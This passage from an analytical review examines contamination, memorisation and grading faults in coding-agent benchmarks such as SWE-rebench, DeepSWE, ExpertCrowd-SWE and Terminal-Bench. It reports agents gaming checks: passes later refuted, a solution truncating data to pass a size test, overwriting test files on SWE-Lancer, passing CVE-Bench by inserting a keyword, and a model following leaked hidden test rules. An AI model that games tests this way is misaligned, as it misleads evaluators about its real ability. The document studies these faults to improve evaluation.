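A lower score on newer tasks does not measure contamination, because the newer tasks differ from Verified in ways other than age. The most important difference is that human annotators screened Verified. GPT-4o scored about twice as high there as on the original SWE-bench, although both sets come from the same projects and the same years. So a lack of screening can halve a score even when the tasks are the same age, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell by about that much, from 39.7% to 21.3%.

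The automatic labels in SWE-rebench do not replace this screen. On test fairness, the labelling model agreed with the human annotators on 67% of held-out examples, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which can lower success rates.

The newer fixes are also longer. The median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines in two files, whereas about a third of the fixes in Verified change only one or two lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in a single file. It solved less than 10% of tasks when the fix changes more than 100 lines or at least three files, and none when it changes seven or more files.

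Familiarity with the projects seems to matter less. The same agent solved 22.96% of the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from eight projects that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of the other 1,103. Zhang and colleagues took the difference as support for overfitting to the SWE-bench projects, but it is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Even on recent issues from these eight projects, the agent scored about 20 points lower than on Verified.

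Memorization could probably explain only part of such a gap. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with disguised repositories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on new SWE-rebench tasks than on Verified. Disguising the repositories in Verified lowered its score by less than two fifths of that gap, and some of that drop may have had other causes.

### Monthly results in 2026

The size of the gap also depends on the month. The project's leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), gives results for 57 tasks created in February 2026, drawn from 46 projects. The January figures come from two secondary sources, the news site AI-Radar and Wizwand's results tracker, *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026). AI-Radar reports 48 January tasks.

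| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

The same models scored 13 to 21 points higher on the February tasks. Between the two batches, Nebius dropped a limit of 80 steps, removed worked examples from the prompt and, on some tasks, told the agent the names and inputs of functions that the tests call. The tasks may also have been easier, and the published figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of the method changes. Only scores from the same batch are comparable, because a chart of the best score in each month would mix progress in the models with changes in the tasks and the rules.

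The published uncertainty for a single batch is misleadingly small. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the leaderboard gives 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points. That error measures how much the score varies when the model repeats the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with a different set of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs, 17 in none, and six in only some runs. Its score thus depends almost entirely on which tasks are in the batch, and the standard error from task selection is about 6 points. The ten best entries in February scored between 60.0% and 65.3%, a difference of about three tasks.

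The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was seventh by average score, but it solved 75.4% of the tasks at least once in five runs, more than any other model. Opus 4.6 solved 70.2% by that measure.

A single batch of tasks can easily mislead, as the results for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 show. Steel.dev (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results, lists GLM-5 at 77.8% on Verified, 3 points behind Opus 4.6. It was 9.6 points behind on the January tasks and 2.5 points behind on the February tasks. The January result alone would suggest that its developer had tuned it to Verified, but the February gap was close to the gap on Verified.

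Nebius has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes one with 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. The standard error from the choice of tasks would be between 4 and 5 points for a batch of that size. The WinCentral, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% with medium reasoning effort and 62.7% with very high effort in runs published around the end of May.

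### Comparing tasks from before and after a model's cutoff

Another way to test for memorization is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff within a single benchmark. The same pipeline produced both groups, so they should be closer in difficulty than Verified and SWE-rebench are. If memorization helps, the model should score higher on the older tasks.

*EvoOtter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. IBM's system writes a test that reproduces the bug described in an issue. A test succeeds if it fails on the old code and passes once the human fix is in. The system starts with several candidate tests, then repeatedly discards the weaker half and has a language model improve the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on 78 of 162 SWE-rebench tasks (48.1%) from before Anthropic released the model in September 2025, and on 124 of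 227 (54.6%) from after. Two variants of the system, which chose the surviving tests differently, also did slightly better on the later tasks.

Ahmed and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suggest that the later tasks may have been easier. The difference of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 5, so the data are compatible with anything from a true advantage of about 4 points for the older tasks to one of 17 for the newer ones. They also split the tasks at the model's release date, so the older group probably includes some that postdate its training data, which would hide part of any effect.

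The larger limitation is that even the older group of tasks dates from 2025. Those issues had been public for months when Anthropic trained the model, so it may remember little about them compared with the issues in Verified, many of which people have copied and discussed for years. The same system solved 65.9% of a set of tasks drawn from Verified, but 48.1% of the SWE-rebench tasks that Sonnet 4.5 could have seen. Memory of old, famous tasks could explain some of that difference, and so could the human screening of Verified.

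Two other comparisons found that a task's age had little effect on scores. Zhang and colleagues tracked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success on SWE-bench-Live by quarter, from early 2024 to early 2025, and saw no clear trend, although the oldest issues were only about a year old when Anthropic released the model in February 2025. Nebius tested 13 models and settings on 117 tasks from January 2025 as well as on the 105 from March and April. Nine did slightly better on the later batch, and only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. These comparisons make it unlikely that a few months of public exposure raise scores much, but they too leave out older tasks.

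The way researchers select tasks can also hide the effect of contamination. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) pooled tasks from six benchmarks, dated from April 2019 to August 2025, into sequences of related bugs that an agent has to fix one after another. It kept only the sequences in which Qwen3.7-Max fixed more than half of the bugs. If Qwen3.7-Max had memorized some of the old fixes, this filter would have kept hard old tasks and dropped equally hard new ones. Any comparison by date would then be between harder old tasks and easier new ones, which could hide another model's memorization of the old ones.

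### Gains on fresh and old tasks

A score on fresh tasks depends on how hard the tasks are, but the difficulty is the same for two models that attempt the same tasks. The most direct test of the sceptical argument is therefore to compare the gain from one model to the next on fresh tasks with the gain between the same two models on Verified. If memorisation inflated the newer model's Verified score more than the older model's, the gain on Verified should be clearly larger than the gain on fresh tasks.

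Few published results allow this comparison, partly because Nebius stops running older models. It dropped GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in January 2026, so none of them has a score for the February tasks. Four pairs of models have results on both kinds of task:

| Older and newer model | Fresh tasks | Gain on fresh tasks | Gain on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 and March 2025 | 105, from March–April 2025 | −0.6 | +4.5 |
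| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 105, from March–April 2025 | +1.0 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 48, from January 2026 | +7.9 | −0.1 (Anthropic), +1.8 (Vals AI) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, writing tests | 389, from January 2025 to March 2026 | +16.4 | +12.9 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 shows the pattern that the sceptical argument predicts. Its later version gained 2.6 points on the January 2025 tasks and an average of about 1 point over the two batches. That average is less than the 4.5 points it gained on Verified, but the batches are too small to rule out that it gained equally on the new tasks and on Verified.

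The two Claude Opus models show the reverse. Their scores on Verified were almost the same, but Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the January tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 43.8%. This is likely because scores near 80% on Verified had little room to rise, since many of the remaining tasks had unfair tests. The slowdown OpenAI saw in Verified scores may therefore have hidden some real progress.

The gain of 7.9 points on 48 tasks amounts to fewer than four tasks, however. When two models attempt the same tasks once each, the standard error of the gain is approximately

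SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where b is the share of tasks that only the newer model solves, c is the share that only the older one solves, and n is the number of tasks. If the two models differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error here is 6.4 points. Averaging over five runs reduces it somewhat, but a true gain of zero remains possible. On the 500 tasks of Verified, the same formula gives 2 points.

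The last row of the table covers far more tasks. Ahmed and colleagues ran their system in the same configuration with both models, except that they set Opus 4.7 to high reasoning effort. Successes rose from 280 to 338 on 449 tasks from Verified, and from 194 to 258 on the 389 SWE-rebench tasks. The gain was 3.5 percentage points larger on SWE-rebench, well within the margin of error. If memory of Verified had produced most of the newer model's gain there, the gain on SWE-rebench should have been much smaller.

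This evidence has two weaknesses. The system wrote tests that reproduce bugs, and remembering a bug's fix might not help a model write such a test. Also, all 389 tasks are older than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, so some may have been in its training data. If so, the newer model may have had an advantage on the supposedly fresh tasks too, and part of the 16.4 points could come from memory. The 162 tasks from before September 2025 are the most likely to have been included.

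The later results support the same reading but are less exact. They also show an improvement on fresh tasks but not on an older benchmark. According to The WinCentral, GPT-5.5 solved 51 SWE-rebench tasks in all five runs, compared with 39 for GPT-5.4, while the two models solved nearly the same number at least once. The newer model had become more reliable on tasks that the older one could sometimes solve. On the older SWE-Bench Pro, where Gupta and colleagues ran both models with a common scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored half a point lower than GPT-5.4.

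The WinCentral also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the SWE-rebench tasks than Opus 4.6 and about as many as Opus 4.7. This is consistent with the 1.5-point gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 that Jain measured on SWE-bench Multilingual with access to the published answers blocked. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reports a gain of 1 point between the same two models, and Vals AI reports 6.6. The results on the fresh tasks are closer to Anthropic's figure.

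The comparisons give little support to the idea that memorization drove most of the gains on Verified in 2025 and early 2026, since most models that improved on Verified also improved on newer tasks. None of the comparisons includes Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 5, which raised the score on Verified from about 81% to 96%. One batch of tasks newer than both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 would be enough for a first check. If the two models had different results on a quarter of 110 tasks, the standard error of the gain would be about 4.5 points, so a real gain of 15 points would be easy to detect.

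## Newly written and withheld tasks

A new task based on an existing GitHub fix doesn't stay new for long, because later models may train on that fix. Some benchmark makers avoid this by writing the tasks themselves. They choose a change to a real project, write a reference solution and tests, and never submit the solution to the project. Others withhold their tasks, so only the people who run the benchmark can read them.

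If nobody published a solution before a model's training ended, the model cannot have memorized it, and an agent cannot copy it from the web or from the project's later history. M and R, the shares of tasks that an agent passes with recalled and retrieved answers, should therefore be close to zero. The model may still know the project well, since the rest of the code is public. It may also have seen similar code in another project, as a human programmer might have. Once a benchmark maker publishes the tasks with their solutions, later models can train on them.

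### DeepSWE

Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, released in May 2026, has 113 newly written tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Its prompts are about half as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. In one task, the agent adds a cookie store to httpx, a Python library for sending web requests. The store must collect cookies from responses, drop the expired ones and build the header for the next request, without changing how the library behaves for programs that don't use the store.

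Datacurve wrote the tests by hand to check what the software does, so a solution's names and structure should not affect whether it passes. According to Epoch AI, each model attempts the full set four times in mini-SWE-agent without internet access, and the score is the share of attempts that pass.

At DeepSWE's release, GPT-5.5 scored 70% on it, GPT-5.4 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE requires much longer changes, which alone can cause a small model to fail every task, so this gap doesn't prove that Pro's scores were inflated.

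The gains between successive models are more informative. Datacurve revised DeepSWE in June, and one model's score changed by 9 points between the two versions, so each row below compares two models on the same version. The DeepSWE scores come from runs at the highest reasoning effort Datacurve lists for each model. The SWE-Bench Pro gains are based on the developers' own figures.

| Older and newer model | DeepSWE version | Scores on DeepSWE | Gain on DeepSWE | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro |
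|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 52% and 67% | +15 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0 | 54% and 58% | +4 | +4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.1 | 59% and 70% | +11 | +11.1 |

The Claude models gained about as much on DeepSWE as on Pro, although DeepSWE had no answers to remember or retrieve. If they had gained on Pro mainly by remembering or retrieving more answers, they should have gained much less on DeepSWE. Even Fable 5 is unlikely to have trained on DeepSWE's tasks, because Anthropic released it only weeks after Datacurve published them. GPT-5.5 improved far more on DeepSWE than on Pro, perhaps because Pro's faulty tests rejected some of its correct work.

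With only 113 tasks, these gains are uncertain. If two models differ on 30% of the tasks, the standard error of the gain is about 5 points, so the 15-point gain is clearly more than chance and the 11-point gain probably is, but the 4-point gain could be noise. Effort settings matter about as much as the model. On version 1.1, GPT-5.5 scored 54% with medium effort and 67% with very high effort.

### Faults in DeepSWE's tests

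A task's reference solution should pass the task's own tests. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran this check on all 113 tasks for less than a dollar. At first every reference solution failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a broken task, an unstable test or a software package that had changed since Datacurve built the task. If no agent could pass those four tasks, they would lower every score by at most 3.5 points.

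*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating tests automatically, also reports four failing reference solutions and three more whose results varied from run to run. Weak tests affected more tasks, accepting an incomplete patch on 36 of the other 106.

Yao and colleagues audited GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on SWE-bench Verified and refuted 7.6% of them. When they applied the same method to 2,848 passing runs by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on version 1.0 of DeepSWE, they refuted 43.5%, which lowered the overall pass rate from 45.7% to 25.8%.

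On the httpx task, for example, the instructions require the cookie store to work wherever the library accepts cookies. Datacurve's tests supplied the store only when a program set up its connection. Nine of the 42 passing solutions crashed when a program passed the store in with a single request. In another task, an agent had to produce a compressed snapshot, and the tests checked only that it was shorter than another snapshot. One solution cut off the end of the data to make it short enough, leaving a file that no program could decompress.

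The 43.5% figure depends heavily on the method. Yao and colleagues also tried a variant that takes less work because it reuses each new test on every other solution to the same task. It refuted 64% of the passing runs, but only half of those verdicts matched their main audit. SWE-ABS, which strengthens tests in advance without using any agent's work, refuted 8.6%.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions. Yao and colleagues found that 29 of the 113 prompts left out a requirement that most models missed. One task, for the text-based interface library Textual, asks for a flag showing whether a log window is "following the end", but doesn't say what the flag should show when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, the reference solution sets it to false, while all 30 passing solutions set it to true if the view is at the end, which is an equally sensible reading. Yao and colleagues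 do not count such differences as errors in their main audit.

If false passes inflated both models' scores by the same proportion, correcting for them would shrink the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 from 15 points to about 8, but GPT-5.5 would still solve 29% more tasks. For the gain to disappear, 56% of GPT-5.5's passes and 43.5% of GPT-5.4's would have to be false. Yao and colleagues' results are totals over all the models, so they cannot rule out such a difference.

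### Scores after publication

In the revision, described in Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the agent commits its changes and the grading software applies them to a clean copy of the project, so an agent can no longer raise its score by tampering with the software that runs the tests. Datacurve also removed some unstable tests and deleted the later project history. It searched the original projects for anything resembling its tasks, found nothing as of June 5, and concluded that no agent could have copied an answer from the history in version 1.0. The post does not mention new tests for the requirements that the old ones missed.

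GPT-5.5 scored 70% on the old version of the benchmark and 67% on the new one, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Claude Fable 5 led in June with 70%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had caught up with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with all four scoring between 71.4% and 72.3%. LLM Reference's results page, *DeepSWE 1.1*, lists a score of 74.3% that an Anthropic system card gives for Anthropic's own runs.

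These later models may have trained on DeepSWE. Datacurve distributes the tests and reference solutions in the same public package as the tasks, and it also publishes the agents' runs. The agent being tested can't see the solutions, but anyone collecting training data can.

A model that had memorized all the reference solutions would pass nearly every task, however strict or arbitrary the tests, because those solutions pass them. The leading models still fail more than a quarter of their attempts, which limits how much they can have memorized. But the best score on Datacurve's own scaffold rose by only about two points between June and October, which is two or three tasks. A few memorized solutions or chance could account for the whole increase.

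### ExpertCrowd-SWE

Withholding tasks protects a benchmark for longer. In November 2026, Toptal, which matches businesses with freelance specialists, released ExpertCrowd-SWE. It has 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 languages, and Toptal keeps 76 of the tasks private. Engineers write the tasks for projects they know well. They are not allowed to base a task on a bug already fixed in public or to publish their solutions. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines.

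Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets. A language model reviewed the closest matches and found no duplicates.

Most benchmarks of this kind give a task either a pass or a fail. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, and the score for a run is

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

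where w is the weight of a criterion and c, between 0 and 1, is how well the agent's change meets it. Two rules can lower the result. If the change fails a criterion that the task's author marked as essential, the grader caps the score at a level below 1, such as 0.6. Fourteen tasks also have conditions that reduce the score to zero, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted criteria and an agent meets eight. It scores 0.8, or 0.6 if one of the two it missed was essential, or zero if it edited the tests.

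A task can enter the benchmark only if its reference solution scores exactly 1 and the unchanged project scores 0. Thirty-five tasks also have a different valid solution to check that the grader accepts it, and 30 have a cheating solution to check that the grader rejects it. These extra checks address the faults that auditors found in DeepSWE, but fewer than half of the tasks have them.

Each of seven models attempted every task five times:

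| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The last column is fairer to compare with a pass rate on another benchmark, because Opus 5.5 earned two thirds of the available credit but completed the whole task in about a quarter of its runs.

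The scores are also low by design, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks for their difficulty to current models. A low score therefore does not show that agents fail most ordinary requests, or that their higher scores elsewhere are inflated. Choosing tasks this way can also distort comparisons between models. While building a task, each author ran it five times with Claude Opus 5. If the selection favored tasks that Opus 5 failed, models with similar weaknesses would score lower than they otherwise would. Opus 5 would get an unfairly low score, partly because some of its failures were bad luck, and its successor's improvement would look too large. Vrdoljak and colleagues did not include Opus 5 in their results.

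Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error and depends on which runs are counted. The researchers discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output length, which affected 27 runs of Opus 5.5, 55 of Gemini 3.8 Flash and none of Astra. If those 27 runs counted as zeros alongside the 500 scored ones, Opus 5.5 would average about 64%, level with Astra. DeepSWE's rules count a run as a failure if it exceeds the time limit or the model's context window.

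DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within a point of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but got less than half of Opus's score on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Leakage could explain this if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was trained on DeepSWE's published solutions and Opus 5.5 was not. Weak tests could also explain it if the DeepSeek model's solutions more often did just enough to pass. But the two benchmarks use different scaffolds and scoring methods, and only ExpertCrowd-SWE selected its tasks for difficulty. Vrdoljak and colleagues call the comparison indicative. A memory probe of the DeepSeek model on the DeepSWE tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

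The results are a baseline for measuring later models on the 76 private tasks. They do not yet measure gains over time, because no model in the study has an earlier version to compare it with. When later models are tested, the 24 public tasks will serve as a check for contamination, since a model that trained on them should improve more on those than on the private ones.

### The private parts of SWE-Bench Pro and Senior SWE-Bench

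SWE-Bench Pro has had private tasks from the start. Deng and colleagues made 731 tasks public and kept 1,134 private, split between a held-out set from 12 projects and a commercial set from 18 codebases owned by start-ups. Scale AI publishes scores on the commercial set but not the tasks.

The commercial tasks come from codebases that were never public, so a model cannot have learned either the fixes or the surrounding code in training. Deng and colleagues report that both leading models of 2025 scored lower on these tasks than on the public ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. GPT-5 therefore ranked slightly ahead on the public tasks but behind on the commercial ones.

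Scale AI presents the drop both as a sign that the commercial tasks are harder and as a more realistic measure of how well agents generalize. It cannot be fully both, because if the tasks are harder, part of the drop is unrelated to memory or familiarity. These figures do not show how large that part is.

The drops are 5 and 8 points. Even if leakage and familiarity caused the whole of both drops, they could not explain a later rise of several dozen points unless their effect grew. If it grew in proportion to the score, Fable 5, which scored 80.3% on the public tasks, would score about 52% on the commercial ones. The gain since GPT-5 would then be 37 points instead of 57, and part of either gain would still come from looser limits on the runs. Testing one 2026 model on the commercial tasks would show whether the gap has grown. The repair by Dan and colleagues covers only the public tasks.

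Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, allows a comparison over time. It has 100 tasks, 50 of them private, and asks agents to build features and investigate bugs while following the project's conventions. Its main measure, the "tasteful" solve rate, is stricter than its basic solve rate. On the July leaderboard described by Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.5%, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, or 33 tasks each. These figures imply that the score covers about 95 tasks, including most of the private ones. The current leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 39.3%.

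Senior SWE-Bench is one of the few benchmarks with private tasks that has results for Opus 5, which scored 96% on SWE-bench Verified. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the odds of solving a task tripled on Verified, by Anthropic's figures, and rose by only about a fifth on Senior SWE-Bench. That fits the sceptical argument better than most of the evidence above. But the gain on Senior SWE-Bench is only four tasks, with a standard error of more than five points, so the true gain could be zero or as high as 15 points. The solve rate is also averaged over the public and private halves, so it doesn't show whether the models did better on the public tasks.

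### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It keeps some of its tasks private but has published others, so leakage could have inflated the horizons of newer models.

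How much it could matter depends on the share of tasks that leaked. Suppose a share q of the tasks at every length has leaked, and the model passes all of those from memory. If it would pass a share p of the rest, its observed success rate is

q + (1 − q)p

If a fraction q of the tasks has leaked and the model solves all of those, its measured success rate reaches one half when its success rate on the other tasks is p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q). At the measured horizon, the model therefore solves fewer than half of the tasks that have not leaked. With a fifth of the tasks leaked, for example, it solves only 37.5% of the others.

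To turn this into a length, assume that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer (measured in doublings), and that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon. The overstatement is then:

| Share of tasks leaked | Measured horizon ÷ real horizon | Equivalent progress at one doubling per seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.6 months |
| 20% | 1.8 | 6 months |
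| 30% | 2.9 | 11 months |
| 40% | 6.5 | 19 months |

The trend from 2019 to 2025 is about ten doublings. Leakage of a fifth of the tasks would explain less than one doubling, even if the oldest models had no help from memory and the newest passed every leaked task. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because published tasks don't always come with published solutions, and models often fail tasks they have seen.

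The argument fails as the share of leaked tasks approaches one half, since a model could then pass half of the tasks of any length from memory. The leaked share therefore matters most among the longest tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the strongest models. If a benchmark has few such tasks, a handful of leaked solutions could change the estimate substantially. Evaluators could check for this by estimating each model's horizon twice, once from the public tasks and once from the private ones.

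## Audits of agent benchmarks outside software repair

Benchmarks for agents that browse the web, use a terminal, serve customers or reproduce research can seldom rely on a software project's own tests. Some graders search the agent's reply for a phrase, some compare the final state of a database with the expected one, and others have a language model judge the work. Any of these methods can accept wrong work or reject correct work. Many of the benchmarks' answers are also published online.

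### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for finding such faults. It covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the skill in question, whether the grader passes exactly the successful attempts, and whether the makers report known weaknesses. They applied it to ten benchmarks:

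- SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs), KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) and BIRD (database queries);
- Cybench (computer security), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant);
- τ-bench (customer service), WebArena (tasks on websites) and OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer).

Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and none met every reporting criterion. The researchers measured the effect of the faults they had newly discovered:

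| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every request that it ought to refuse | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant text around an answer and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
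| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed and the automatic checks stopped working | 28 points too low |

Neither the 38% on τ-bench nor the 100% on SWE-Lancer measures how much any real agent's score is inflated. The 38% is the score of an agent that does nothing, which beat the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. Doing nothing can pass because the correct response to some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, is to refuse. An agent that looks up the rules and refuses has earned its pass. Weak agents pass these tasks by giving up more often than strong ones do, so the fault probably makes gains between models look too small. The 100% is what an agent could score by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

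The KernelBench figure comes from real output, but only from programs that one earlier project produced. On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken. UI-TAR, the agent that Zhu and colleagues tested, therefore lost the full 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all 13.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes. To detect attacks that make a database pause, the grader only looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 points. In another kind of attack, an agent could pass by contacting a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the website into doing so. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10 points.

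The review describes the benchmarks as they were in mid-2025, and its examples involve models that are now several generations old. ServiceNow has since released WebArena Verified, an audited version of WebArena.

### Terminal-Bench before and after its repair

A more recent audit measured what repairs do to the scores of many agents at once. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks had passed human review and attempts to cheat them before release. Agents gathered user complaints and records of earlier runs and proposed repairs, and the maintainers decided which to accept. The result, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changes 28 tasks. Some had more than one fault:

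- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required a database file to stay unchanged down to the last byte, which the instructions never mentioned.
- Twelve tasks had stopped working properly because a software package, website or online service had changed.
- Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or computing power.

The researchers ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Across all agents, the pass rate rose on 17 of the 28 repaired tasks and fell on 10. One task went from 5% to 80%. The largest fall was from 53% to 37%, on a task where a broken set-up had left the old grader without the text it needed for comparison, so it had accepted wrong answers. The average pass rate on the 28 tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly 4 points to a score on all 89 tasks.

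The effect on gains was much smaller. A straight line through the 19 results gives

new score = 1.04 × old score + 2.1

so an agent that led another by 20 points on the faulty version led by about 21 on the repaired one. Recht and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced ImageNet's test images. Close comparisons were less stable, with individual scores moving by up to 12 points and agents by up to three places in the ranking.

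Time limits mattered more than the faults for some comparisons. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's plain scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed 32 times as long. A newer model can therefore score higher than an older one by working faster, even if it would solve no more tasks with unlimited time.

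Buchanan and colleagues also tried their method on 34 tasks drawn at random from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. The method flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. The reviewers also found faults that the method had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

Repairs of this kind do not remove contamination, and recent signs of it have appeared in terminal tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. It uses a language model to search each agent's reasoning for rules that existed only in the hidden tests. The search found such rules on one task for K3 (1.6%) and nine for K3.1 Pro (14.3%).

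In one task, the agent had to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't specify any. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model could have guessed them. Guessing less easily explains the result of an earlier experiment, in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited task files to contradict a hidden rule and K3.1 kept following the hidden rule.

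The paper does not report how many of the nine tasks K3.1 Pro passed. If it passed all nine only because it knew the rules, and K3 gained nothing from the one it knew, recall would account for 14 points of the gain between the two models. Recall probably contributed less, because an agent that knows a rule must still complete the task.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, it has only the README file for guidance. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

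CORE-Bench's makers declared it solved in December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The automatic grader gave Opus 4.5 with Claude Code 77.8%, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Code*, but the score was near the maximum after the makers corrected some grading errors by hand.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then searched the records of strong agents' runs for further faults. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 were affected.

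| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Grader rejects a valid answer, such as an unrounded number | 7 |
| Data or software no longer available, or results that vary between runs | 4 |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 |
| Wrong reference answer | 1 |
| Answer obtainable without reproducing the research | 20 |

Weaker agents had rarely exposed these faults because they often failed at the first step, installing old software packages that conflict with one another. Without running the code, they could not produce a correct answer for the grader to reject.

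In one task, the makers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. After several strong agents failed the task without any visible mistake, two more runs showed that the answer changes from run to run. To answer another question, an agent must give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it can guess from the plotting software's default color order.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones, which left 39 tasks in the corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1. Scores stayed high without the shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks using the benchmark's own scaffold, and several other agents missed only one. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%, 12 points higher than on the old version, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks changed. The old version's faults seem to have lowered strong agents' scores overall.

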